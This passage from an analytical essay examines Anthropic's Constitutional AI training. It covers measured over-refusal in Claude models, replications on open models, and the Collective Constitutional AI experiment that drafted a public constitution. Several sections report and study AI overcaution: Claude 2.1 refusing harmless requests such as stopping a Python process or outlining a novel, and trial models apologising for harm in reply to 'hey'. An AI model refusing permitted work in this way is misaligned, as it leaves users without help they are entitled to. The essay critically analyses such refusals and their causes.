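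The word counts are the closest thing to an outside measure of evasiveness. A sixteen-word answer can fit a refusal and perhaps one short reason. On stereotypes, the subject of several sample answers in the December 2022 paper, ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote more than three times as much as Claude. But length is a crude guide, since a good reason can be brief and padding makes a reply longer. Claude also gave the longest answers of any model to the medical and legal questions.

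Wang and colleagues counted refusals, rebuttals, and general advice with a suitable disclaimer as harmless, so a flat "I can't help with that" scored as well as the reasoned objection that Constitutional AI was supposed to produce. Because every question was risky, the test also could not detect an assistant that refused too much.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The first public reports on Claude 2 conflicted. In launch week, Gizmodo's reporter found that it would not write a poem, a story or a news article, and that it said it lacked context when asked for a chronological list of Star Trek films. *AI #21*, a weekly roundup of AI news from the same month, summarised early reports from many users, who found Claude 2 creative and funny and did not think that harmlessness had crippled it. Neither source gives any counts. Several of the refusals that Gizmodo described had no obvious connection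 to harm, so they are poor evidence about harmlessness training.

Better figures exist for Claude 2.1, released in November 2023. XSTest is a set of about 200 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as a request for Harry Potter's criminal history. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic reported that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of them, and Claude 3 Opus 9%.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write toxic requests and rewrite each one as several harmless requests that might still cause a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten request was safe. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the resulting 80,000 prompts, compared with 49% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

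The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke refusals, because a random sample of real requests produces very few. Ordinary users would therefore not have seen refusals at these rates, but they still ran into the problem. Cui and colleagues cite a complaint on the forum Hacker News that Claude 2.1 had refused to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program.

The researchers also picked out about 1,000 harder prompts, each of which several of the largest or newest models had refused:

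| Model | Share of the harder prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 96.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 57.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% |

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing prompts that models had already refused exaggerates the refusal rates, and they consider the full set a better guide to normal use. Llama 2, which learned from human labels, refused almost as many of the selected prompts as Claude 2.1 did, so over-refusal is not unique to AI feedback. Across all 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also generally refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

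The results for Opus depended heavily on the test. It had largely stopped wrongly refusing prompts on XSTest, but it had barely improved on the harder prompts. Cui and colleagues think XSTest has become too easy for recent models. The problem later shrank. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of a sample of OR-Bench prompts, still more than the six open models in the same test, which refused between 0.7% and 5.3%.

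None of these tests records whether the model explained its refusals. In an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 model card, a user asked for help with the outline of a science fiction novel, and Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds. The response was not evasive by the 2022 definition, because the model explained its objection, but the objection was wrong. Constitutional AI may well have taught Claude to explain its refusals while doing little to stop it from refusing harmless requests, and refusing a harmless request is usually worse for the user than failing to explain a refusal.

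These results indicate that the method did not end unnecessary refusals in the released models. Whether it made refusals less curt remains open. The only outside evidence is the word counts for Claude 1, which don't suggest that it did.

### Why Claude 2.1 refused so much

The list of principles may have contributed to wrong refusals, since dozens of the 58 favour the less harmful or less objectionable response and very few favour helping. But Anthropic says most of the principles stayed the same from May 2023 to Claude 3, and the one addition it describes concerned people with disabilities. Wrong refusals on XSTest still fell by about three-quarters. Opus also refused fewer of these prompts than the smaller Claude 3 models, which as far as anyone knows had the same constitution. Something other than the wording of the principles must explain most of the drop.

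The weight given to harmlessness is another possibility. Suppose an assistant gains a reward of $b$ for answering a harmless request, loses $c$ for answering a harmful one, and gets nothing for refusing. If the chance that a request is harmful is $p$, answering pays on average only when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the assistant should answer whenever the chance of harm is below 50%. If $c$ is nine times $b$, the threshold drops to 10%. An assistant with the same principles will then refuse "kill a Python process" if it thinks the request is 20% likely to be harmful. A more capable model that puts the chance at 2% will answer under either weighting. This greatly simplifies the training, but it shows how Opus could refuse less often just by understanding the questions better, which is how Anthropic interpreted its result.

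The evasive research models from April 2022 and October 2023 both had too little training in helpfulness, which gives some support to the weighting explanation. But Anthropic has never disclosed the proportions it used for Claude.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that turning a whole constitution into a single reward score loses information and often leads to over-refusal. This is plausible, since one score cannot show whether an answer scored low for being dangerous or for being unhelpful. But it can't be the whole explanation, because RLHF also uses a single score, and the models in Cui and colleagues' test varied enormously.

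*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) offers a way to study the weights directly. It converts Claude's 2026 constitution into separately scored behaviours, uses AI feedback to set a starting weight for each, and lets a developer change the weights one at a time. For example, it scores excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so that reducing one doesn't automatically reward the other. If Anthropic had kept such scores in 2023, it could have looked up how much each behaviour added to a refusal's score. Instead, each comparison used one randomly drawn principle, and the preference model didn't keep the principles' effects separate.

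Other product training could also have produced refusals. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* describes the model as similar to Claude 2 in most respects, but significantly more likely to decline to answer than to state something false. Anthropic tested this on 150 factual questions, many of them very hard, such as the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, and gave credit for admitting uncertainty. Training for this may have taught the model to decline more generally, in which case Claude 2.1's refusal rates would overstate those of the original Claude 2.

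For Claude 3, Anthropic used customer feedback to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 had refused, and made what it called targeted improvements. This direct work on the problem probably explains part of the fall in refusals.

Instructions added when a user sends a message can also affect how often a model refuses. In the Claude 3 card, Anthropic explains that it instructs the model to respond more cautiously when a prompt is flagged as breaking its usage policy, and that it blocks responses to the worst prompts. If it did something similar with Claude 2, some of the refusals users saw had little to do with training. Such instructions can have a large effect. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones.

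### Tests on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot retrain Claude, but they can apply the method to publicly downloadable models. Zhang (2025) did this in *Constitution or Collapse?* with Llama 3-8B, a Meta model less than a sixth the size of the largest model in the December 2022 paper.

Zhang first trained the pretrained model to follow instructions and kept this version as the baseline. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic's published data, and critiqued and revised its answers using the research principles. Zhang fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of the revised conversations. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each question, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the less harmful one. This produced 5,000 comparisons for training.

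Instead of training a preference model, Zhang used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant on the comparisons themselves. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a reference copy of the model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely than it was for the reference copy, and the rejected answer less likely. The loss doesn't use the judge's confidence, so the labels are hard labels, which had worked worse than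 soft ones in Anthropic's research.

The results were these:

| Measure | Baseline | After Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation quality, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation quality, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The method clearly reduced harm, even in a small model and with little data. But a 42% failure rate is still very high, and the baseline had no safety training.

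Zhang attributes the loss of quality to refusals of toxic questions, but repetition seems at least as likely a cause. The model had begun to repeat its closing pleasantries, wishing the user a great day over and over, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revised answers. Both training stages also used only harmful questions, without the ordinary requests used in the original method.

Zhang did not test for refusals of harmless requests, but one worked example bears on evasiveness. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer declines because "it would require an immense amount of research". The other explains that robbery has serious consequences and that a robber's success is no reason for celebration. Asked to compare the two for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, GPT-4o chose the first. Neither answer is toxic or racist, so the principle gave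 the judge little basis for choosing, and the model being trained learned to prefer the evasive answer. One example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that replacing crowdworkers with an AI judge doesn't by itself fix the earlier problem of evasiveness, because the principle also has to reward an explanation.

*C3AI* reports an effective constitution of only 15 principles, chosen from 58 with a statistical method that groups related items. This fits Anthropic's early finding that using more principles did not reduce harm. *Statutory AI* (2026) found that the content of the rules did affect the results. It compared constitutional principles with legal norms as the basis for critique and revision, using 1,000 prompts and three models. Among the prompts where only one approach succeeded, the legal norms were the successful approach about 1.5 to 4.5 times as often as the constitutional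 principles.

Under the constitutional principles, GPT-5 classified 14.5% to 29.5% of the responses as still vulnerable, depending on which model wrote them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 19.2% to 42.8% of the same responses as vulnerable. The two judges differed by 13 percentage points on one model's answers, so the choice of judge could easily affect the results more than a modest improvement in training.

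### The missing comparison

Anthropic has not published a comparison of Claude versions that differ only in whether humans or an AI supplied the harmlessness labels, and none of this evidence can replace one. Zhang's study also had no version trained on human labels.

A fair test of AI feedback would use the same prompts, the same helpfulness comparisons and the same number of harmlessness labels for every version of the assistant. Human labelers would need instructions to prefer refusals that give reasons. Another version, trained on labels from an AI asked only to pick the less harmful response, would show whether the list of principles mattered. Judges would score harmful answers, needless refusals and unexplained refusals separately.

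By October 2023, Anthropic was in a good position to run such a test. It had a helpful-only version of Claude 1.3, and its researchers had already run a similar comparison of principles. But the test would have required training at least one extra assistant that Anthropic had no plan to sell.

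## How 1,000 Americans drafted a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic trained two extra assistants for a controlled comparison of two constitutions. It trained one with the Standard constitution, the 58 principles it used for Claude. It trained the other with the Public constitution, 75 principles based on statements that about 1,000 Americans had written or voted on.

Anthropic ran the public process with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that had spent the year trying out ways for the public to influence AI development. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisation said Anthropic's method appealed to it because written principles are easier for the public to understand and contribute to than traditional training methods.

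The participants voted on short statements one at a time and could add their own, but they never met or drafted a text together. Researchers then selected, merged and reworded the most widely accepted statements. Almost every step involved a choice that could have changed the final list. Anthropic published many of these choices in October 2023, along with alternatives it had considered.

### Choosing the participants

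The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults who were roughly representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers depended on PureSpectrum's demographic tools, which did not let them include race as a criterion.

The researchers also considered advertising on social media, writing op-eds, asking their own contacts, or starting with groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning and letting members recruit others. Any of these would probably have attracted people already interested in AI. The researchers chose a national sample as a reasonable and manageable first step.

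However, they also screened people for an interest in AI. To take part, people had to report both discussing generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and reading news about it in the past four months. In pilot runs without this filter, some submissions were far off topic. One participant asked whether the reader was "going on vacation".

Because of the filter, the participants were probably a good deal more interested in AI than other Americans, even if they matched them in age and income. In a June 2024 paper on the experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project argued that the filter was unlikely to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently talked and read about it.

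### Statements and votes

The process ran on Polis, an open-source website for collecting opinions from large groups. Participants write short statements, and Polis shows them to others, who can agree, disagree or pass. Taiwan's government had used it when deciding how to regulate Uber.

The main alternative to Polis was All Our Ideas, which shows people two statements and asks which they prefer. The team built a prototype with it but abandoned it just before launch, partly because both organisations had already worked with the Polis team. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the Polis developers' own account of their system, describes All Our Ideas as ideal when people generally agree with a set of ideas but have different priorities. That turned out to fit this project. Polis recorded which rules people accepted but not which they cared about most, so agreeing that an AI should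 be friendly counted as much as agreeing that it should not endorse torture.

Under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", participants read that a team of AI researchers would use the results to train a chatbot. Polis normally lets people add a statement whenever they like. The researchers changed this so that everyone first had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. In total, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (The researchers give an average of 34 votes per person, but for 1,002 people it would be 38. DailyAI reported 1,094 participants, which gives about 35, so the published average may include people whom the researchers later removed as invalid.)

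The first participants needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote 21 seed statements. In an earlier pilot without seeds, people had been confused about what kind of statement to submit. The researchers based seven of the seeds on the Standard constitution, including one against endorsing "torture, slavery or cruelty". They wrote the others to cover a wider range of views and made some deliberately contentious, such as one about protecting free speech even when the content might be harmful.

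The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant, unintelligible or technically infeasible, or that were about product features instead of values. It rewrote statements instead of removing them where it could. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

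Moderation left 275 statements, so about three-quarters of the submissions never reached the final count. Many removals were surely uncontroversial, but some took judgement. One rejected statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, and another would have had the company keep people with criminal records from using it. A constitution could not make a chatbot do either, which is a good reason to leave them out, but excluding them also limited the public to proposing the kind of rules that Constitutional AI could use.

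### Two opinion groups

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus rather than a simple vote count. Polis calculates this score to stop a large majority from overriding a smaller group.

Polis first groups people by how they voted. It records each agreement as +1, each disagreement as −1 and each pass as 0, and fills in missing votes with the average vote on the statement. It then uses a standard technique called principal components analysis to reduce this table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm tries dividing the map into two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly, which in this case was two.

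These groups depend only on how people voted. The researchers did not compare them by age, income or any other characteristic, partly for privacy and partly because they did not want to claim to speak for particular demographics. Their analysis therefore does not show whether the two groups matched any familiar division in American society.

For each statement $s$, the group-aware consensus score is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees, multiplied by the same estimate for every other group:

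$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

*Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, estimates the chance that someone in a group agrees with a statement. The estimate is the number of people in the group who agreed plus 1, divided by the group's total votes on the statement plus 2. These additions keep a few early votes from producing an extreme estimate. Passes count in the total, so a pass lowers the estimate just as a disagreement does.

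Suppose 98 people in group A vote on a statement and 89 agree. The estimate is 90/100, or 0.90. In group B, 39 of 48 people agree, which gives 40/50, or 0.80. The score is

$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$$

The lowest score that got a statement into the Public constitution was 0.723. This statement would fall just short, even though 128 of the 146 people who voted on it (88%) agreed. To pass, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each group if the groups agree equally, or about 72% in one group if the other is unanimous.

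Other scoring rules would have ranked some statements differently. Remesh, another platform the team considered, scores a statement by its approval in the group that likes it least, according to *The Structure of Bridging*, a mathematical study of such rules (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026). The table applies both rules to the statement above and to two other invented ones.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Polis: product | Remesh: lowest |
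|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.80 |
| 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.731 | 0.85 |
| 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.735 | 0.75 |

The third statement ranks last with Remesh but first with Polis, where near-unanimous agreement in group A makes up for the quarter of group B that doesn't agree.

The Computational Democracy Project points out that the scores also depend on how the clustering algorithm divides people into groups. Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division, since it may miss other important disagreements. They propose splitting people by their votes on each of the other statements in turn and averaging the results. In their experiments, these rankings were much more robust than Polis's when many votes were missing.

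That matters because most of the possible votes were missing. With 1,002 people and 275 statements, about 275,000 votes were possible, and the 38,252 votes cast were at most 14% of them. The average statement received no more than about 139 votes. If 70 people from each group vote on a statement, a score of 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a statement that just missed the cut-off could easily have passed with a different set of voters. A different set of voters would not have changed the result for statements far above or below the cut-off.

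### The cut-off

The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and had no obvious cutoff, so the researchers chose one that would match the length of the Standard constitution. Two people separately broke its 58 principles into distinct ideas, settled their differences, and arrived at 95. They did the same for the public's statements and accepted them in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

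The researchers made the public constitution about as long and dense as Anthropic's because they planned to use Anthropic's training methods unchanged, and thought these were more likely to work on a constitution similar to the one they had worked on before. This also made the two lists easier to compare. But it meant that Anthropic's earlier list determined how much of the public's input counted. If Anthropic had written a shorter constitution, the public's would have been shorter too, even with the same votes.

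The researchers could have matched the number of principles instead of ideas, or picked another threshold. A more interesting option, mentioned in the 2024 paper, was to keep every statement but use those with higher scores more often in training, which would have given popular principles more influence than marginal ones. Instead, they treated statements scoring 0.96 and 0.73 equally and left out one scoring 0.72.

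Few statements divided people sharply. The researchers measured this with a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed. An even split gives 1, and unanimous agreement or disagreement gives 0. The median was 0.25, the score of a statement with which 85% of people agreed and 10% disagreed, while the rest passed.

Some of this agreement probably came from how general the statements were. The Collective Intelligence Project later worked with groups including Sri Lankan journalists and Nigerian influencers. In its report on that work, *Community Models*, it observed that people easily agree on ideas like "be fair" but find it much harder to define what an AI should then do.

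### From statements to principles

Many of the accepted statements repeated each other. Three people separately worked out which ones to merge and then agreed on a final version. One group of three became a single principle:

- "The AI should not say racist or sexist things."
- "AI should not encourage racism."
- "AI should not discriminate on race or sexual preference."

The merged principle favours the response that does least to express or encourage racism and sexism, or to discriminate by race or sexual preference. It summarises the three original statements faithfully but is slightly broader, since none of them mentioned *encouraging* sexism. Participants voted on the original statements, not on the merged principles.

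The researchers debated whether to merge duplicate statements. Keeping them would arguably have reflected majority opinion better, because an idea that many people submitted would have come up more often in training. But participants saw only some of the statements, so they might have repeated an idea because they didn't know someone else had already submitted it. Anthropic also didn't know how a long, repetitive list would affect training. It wrote afterwards that it was not sure it had made the right trade-off.

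Merging also introduced a difference between the two constitutions that had nothing to do with anyone's values. The Standard constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless", but the researchers removed many of the public's. They merged ten statements about bias and objectivity into four, and thirteen about facts and honesty into eight. (Some repetition survived: principle 2 favours a response close to the truth, and principle 16 favours one that is as truthful as possible.)

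Participants had written rules such as "The AI should not do X", a form the researchers thought would come more naturally to them. The feedback model needs instructions for choosing between two responses, so the last step was to reword the rules. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Translating the public's statements into principles turns rules into comparisons. A person who votes that an AI should never provide misinformation is asking for a prohibition, but the corresponding principle favours the response that is "least intended to provide misinformation". If both responses contain misinformation, the feedback model still has to choose one. The Standard constitution also uses comparisons, so this is more a limit of the training method than a fault in the translation.

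The researchers considered putting each statement unchanged into a fixed template for choosing the response most consistent with it. That would have involved less editing, but they preferred to stay close to a style they knew worked.

Some principles remained too vague to help a feedback model much. Principle 4 favours the response with "the most good qualities", principle 71 the "most worthwhile" one, and principle 74 the "most acceptable". Each presumably began as a statement that hardly anyone could object to, and group-aware consensus scores such statements highly.

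### The Public constitution beside the Standard one

To compare the lists, the researchers labelled each principle with a word or two, such as "objectivity", and looked for matches. They found that roughly half the concepts overlapped, though the figure depends on how they judged borderline cases. For example, they counted the public's principle on sexual harassment as a match for Anthropic's broader one on insulting, harassing or hateful responses.

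The seed statements account for a little of the overlap. At least nine of the 21 are recognisable among the 75 principles, including five of the seven that the researchers had based on the Standard constitution. One of these five is the first example of overlap in Anthropic's published comparison, a principle on freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, which the public approved.

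The researchers thought the seeds were unlikely to have mattered much, since only the earliest voters were more likely to see them than other statements. The results mostly support this view. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reached the cut-off, as did fewer than half of all 275 statements, so the seeds had no obvious advantage. Nine principles are also too few to explain an overlap of about half.

The differences are easier to see by subject:

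| Subject | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Several principles on being unbiased, factual and presenting all sides | No close match for presenting all sides |
| Disability | Favours responses that are accessible and adaptable | No specific principle |
| Tricks to get around the rules | Favours the response "not easily led astray" | No specific principle |
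| Medical, legal and financial advice | No specific principle | Three principles |
| Suitability for children | No specific principle | One principle |
| Non-Western audiences | No specific principle | Four principles |

The clearest difference is the emphasis on objectivity. The number of separate statements on the subject before merging suggests that the emphasis came from more than a few enthusiasts. The disability principle was less predictable. Roose (2023), in a newspaper column on the experiment titled *A Collective Constitution for AI*, reported that participants overwhelmingly supported the statement it was based on.

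The public also tended to describe what an AI should do, while Anthropic's list focuses on what it should avoid. More than half of the public's principles encourage a quality, such as being creative, friendly or easy to understand. Almost none came from an existing document, although number 32 closely follows Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

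The public's list and Anthropic's agree in substance about AI systems that seek power, but differ in detail. The public favoured responses that do not threaten humanity or try to control, rule or lead people, and one of its principles was to choose the response with the least "jealousy towards humans". The public's list had few counterparts to Anthropic's many principles about what an AI implies about its own desires, feelings and identity.

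The public's list, like Anthropic's, contains conflicts that the researchers left for the model to resolve. Principle 72 favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter". Under Principle 66, the feedback model should not choose responses that help with unlawful acts. The answer to a user who asks how to pick a neighbour's lock will depend on which principle has more influence.

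### What the public left out

A statement could miss the cut-off because few people in either group agreed with it, or because one group agreed with it much more than the other. Agreement rates of 0.30 in both groups give a score of 0.09, while rates of 0.95 and 0.30 give about 0.29, which is still far below the cut-off.

In Anthropic's examples of low agreement, participants rejected the statements that AI "should not give advice", "should have emotion" and "should be an ordained minister". They also rejected a statement against training AI with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

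Anthropic gives two examples of statements that divided the groups. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Anthropic calls these "conflicting public statements", but both were seed statements, numbers 19 and 20 on the researchers' own list. The groups did disagree, though on a question the researchers had chosen.

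The researchers had tagged eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial. Only the one against endorsing conspiracy theories has a recognisable counterpart in the Public constitution. The other seven presumably scored too low. One said that an AI should act in support of democracy, two took opposite sides of the question about individuals and the common good, and the rest concerned non-Western perspectives, marginalised communities, historical injustices and free speech.

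## Training on the public's principles: problems and results

Anthropic's researchers trained one assistant with the Public constitution and another with the Standard constitution, and called them the Public model and the Standard model. Both were the size of Claude Instant, Anthropic's cheaper commercial model, so that the team could repeat the training quickly and stay within its computing budget.

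In the 2024 paper on the experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote that they had trained both models with the methods "exactly as described" in the December 2022 paper, and that only the constitution differed. Both models had the same pretraining data, human comparisons of helpfulness, prompts for harmlessness, number of training steps, and random seeds, which are the numbers that determine the random choices in training.

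No published comparison of commercial Claude models is nearly as well controlled. But both models learned from AI harmlessness labels, so the experiment tests the choice of principles, not the choice between human and AI feedback. The researchers also report only one finished model for each constitution. Identical seeds don't remove chance, because the two training runs diverge as soon as their labels differ. Several runs with each constitution would have shown how much models trained on the same principles differ by chance.

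The supervised stage needs critique and revision requests, but neither constitution contains any, and Anthropic does not explain which ones it used beyond the phrase "exactly as described." If the team reused the 2022 requests for both models, the public's principles had no influence until the reinforcement learning stage.

The researchers also tested a third model, Claude Instant 1.2, which Anthropic was already selling. It had the same size, architecture and pretraining data as the other two models, and the researchers used it to check that the training of those two had worked.

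### An apology for "hey"

Anthropic called the first versions of both models "annoying". When a user wrote "hey", the models would apologize for their "previous responses", which they called inappropriate and harmful, even though there were none.

The researchers traced the fault to the preference model. Harmlessness comparisons made up a large share of its training data, and the model came to reward harmless responses much more than helpful ones. The team gave the harmlessness data less weight in the model's loss and used human evaluations to find a better balance.

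A loss weight multiplies the errors from one kind of data before training adds them to the rest. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues had experimented with this form:

$$L = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

They had fewer comparisons for harmlessness than for helpfulness, so they tried values from 1 to 10 for the weight $\lambda$. The 2023 team had the opposite problem and needed to lower the weight.

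An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the preference model cannot tell whether a user who writes "hey" is being friendly or is about to try to provoke the assistant. It has to score two replies, a greeting and an apology. In helpfulness comparisons of this kind, the greeting wins 90% of the time. In harmlessness comparisons, the apology wins 90% of the time. If there are four harmlessness comparisons for every helpfulness comparison, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance that the greeting wins is

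$$q = \frac{0.9 + 4\lambda \times 0.1}{1 + 4\lambda}$$

The prediction determines the gap between the two scores:

| Weight on harmlessness data ($\lambda$) | Predicted chance that the greeting wins | Greeting's score minus apology's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | −1.05 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 67% | +0.71 |

With the same principles and labels, the assistant learns to apologise when reinforcement learning has full weight, but to say hello when it has a tenth of that weight.

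Anthropic has not published the mixture or the weight it used in 2023. Bai and colleagues gave the number of comparisons of each kind for the December 2022 research, but no weight. With their numbers and a weight of 1, the greeting in the example would have a 44% chance of winning, so the preference model would still slightly favour the apology.

The example depends on the preference model confusing friendly users with hostile ones. A model that separated them perfectly would learn the right preference for each, and the weight would hardly matter. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues suggested that larger preference models were better at telling them apart. When they raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, a model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%.

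On that evidence, the 2023 team had little reason to expect trouble, and it wrote afterwards that the weighting mattered "a lot more than we anticipated". The two findings are compatible because accuracy measures only which of two responses gets the higher score, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap and reinforces any response that scores well. A preference model can therefore be right about nearly all its test comparisons and still lead to bad behavior in the assistant trained with it.

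The weighting explains why the assistants apologised so readily, but their wording probably came from the supervised stage, which would have taught them to write answers revised after a critique. "Upon further reflection" sounds like such an answer. Both finished models still began some refusals with "I apologize, upon reflection", a small sign that the supervised stage was part of their training.

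### Prompts that did not fit the principles

The second problem was that the team used the same database of prompts for both models, although some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. Anthropic called this "likely a mistake", but the team discovered it too late to fix it.

For instance, the public's principle on disability is irrelevant to a question about stealing a car. An assistant would learn much about accessibility only if the database included prompts in which a disabled user asks for something.

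The division between human and AI labels made the mismatch worse. Many of the qualities the public asked for, such as creativity and clarity, matter most when a user makes an ordinary request. But the AI comparisons used the harmlessness prompts, and the human comparisons of helpfulness did not use either constitution. The public's wish for creative answers therefore influenced the model's responses to provocative prompts more directly than its responses to ordinary requests, such as writing a poem.

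The shared database probably made the two models more alike. With a different database for each, nobody could have told whether a difference between the models came from the principles or from the prompts. A single larger database, with prompts relevant to both lists, would have avoided this.

### Was this how Anthropic trained Claude?

The experiment is useful evidence about Anthropic's commercial training because the company used its published method in the same year it released Claude and Claude 2. The researchers applied the method to a model of commercial size, with the constitution Anthropic used for Claude, and the resulting assistant performed about as well as Claude Instant 1.2. They took this as a sign that their training had worked as expected, which makes sense only if they thought the published method should produce something close to the commercial model.

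Sharma and colleagues reported that the labels for Claude 2's preference model were also divided between human and AI judgements in the same way.

Similar performance is weaker evidence, because scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics depend heavily on pretraining. All three models shared the same pretraining, so quite different fine-tuning could have produced nearly the same scores.

The lowered loss weight is more revealing. Only the October 2023 post mentions it. The 2024 paper states that the team followed the December method exactly and does not discuss the weight. Anthropic's researchers were evidently willing to describe training as following the December paper even after adjusting a setting that determined whether the assistant could answer a greeting. Anthropic may have been just as loose when its May 2023 post referred readers to the same paper on Claude's training. Claude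 did not answer greetings with apologies, so whoever trained it must also have found a workable balance, but Anthropic has not published it.

The team also found the method harder to use than expected. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure the researchers could have trained the models without working "very closely with the original developers". Yuntao Bai and Saurav Kadavath, listed first and second on the December paper, were among those who helped. If colleagues at the same company needed this much help, the paper leaves out much practical knowledge. An outsider who followed it exactly might well end up with an assistant that apologises for no reason, even if Claude was trained in the same two stages.

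Anthropic warned that Claude Instant 1.2 also had "product-relevant features" that made it unsuitable for a strict comparison with the trial models. The company does not name these features. They could come from extra training, for instance on tasks that customers cared about, or they could be instructions or filters added around the model. All three models shared their size, architecture and pretraining data, so the features were presumably added after pretraining.

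This is one of the few places where Anthropic acknowledges that a commercial model had something its published method and constitution did not supply. The acknowledgement is evidence against the strictest version of the published-method reading, in which Anthropic changed only the principles, but it does not support the idea that people labelled harmful responses. It concerns Claude Instant, and Anthropic made no such statement about Claude 2, although a company that adds features to its cheaper model probably adds them to its main one as well.

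In 2023 the name Constitutional AI covered several closely related procedures, even within Anthropic's research. Kundu and colleagues, for example, left out the supervised stage and still used the name. It is reasonable to think that Claude was trained with a procedure of this kind that did not exactly match any published version.

### Test scores and human ratings

The researchers tested all three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems for schoolchildren. Workers in the United States, hired through Surge AI, also made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Anthropic reported these scores, with Claude Instant 1.2 fixed at zero on the Elo scales:

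| Measure | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The choice of constitution made no noticeable difference to the models' knowledge or mathematical ability. This is unsurprising, since neither list of principles was meant to teach these things. But it rules out one worry about letting the public write the principles, that an unfamiliar list might accidentally damage a model's abilities.

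The two models also tied on helpfulness. The Standard model's two-point Elo lead means that people would prefer it in 50.3% of comparisons. A large difference would have been strange, because both models were trained to be helpful on the same human data.

The harmlessness scores are less clear. The Standard model leads by 22 points, which means that people would choose its response about 53% of the time. In October 2023 Anthropic reported no significant differences, but the 2024 paper describes this gap as "only just" significant. The paper's table also mislabels the scores as harmfulness, and its text says that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*, when it must mean harmless. If two models were equally harmless, one or the other would still win at least 53% of 500 comparisons by chance about one time in five. The Elo scores are somewhat more reliable than this suggests,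 because they also draw on each model's comparisons with Claude Instant, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

If the difference is real, the way the researchers edited the public's statements may have contributed to it. They merged repeated ideas only in the public's list, so a principle drawn at random from the Standard list was more likely to be a general instruction to choose the less harmful response.

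### Bias

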